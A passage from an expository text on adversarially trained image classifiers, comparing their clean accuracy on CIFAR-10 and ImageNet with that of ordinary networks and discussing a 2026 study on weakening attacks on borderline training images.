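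These averages include many old networks, and the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed. On CIFAR-10, robust networks published in 2019 trailed that year's best ordinary network by an average of 12.4 points, and those published in 2024 trailed by 8.1. On ImageNet, the gap fell from 25.0 to 13.7 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network.

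It is harder to say how much of this remaining gap is due to adversarial training. *VanillaBench* has no ordinarily trained WideResNet-70-16, so it uses a WideResNet-40-8 with 95.34% clean accuracy for comparison. The 2023 network, at 93.25%, is only 2.1 points lower. But the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without generated images, so the true loss from adversarial training is probably larger. A fair test would train an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 on the same 50 million images.

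Attacking borderline images at full strength during training may also lower clean accuracy without making the network more robust. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified as borderline the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Attacking these images with a tenth of the usual budget, or not at all, left the network's robustness almost unchanged, while clean accuracy varied with the strength of the attack. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. If the result holds for larger networks and datasets, this part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable even without more data.
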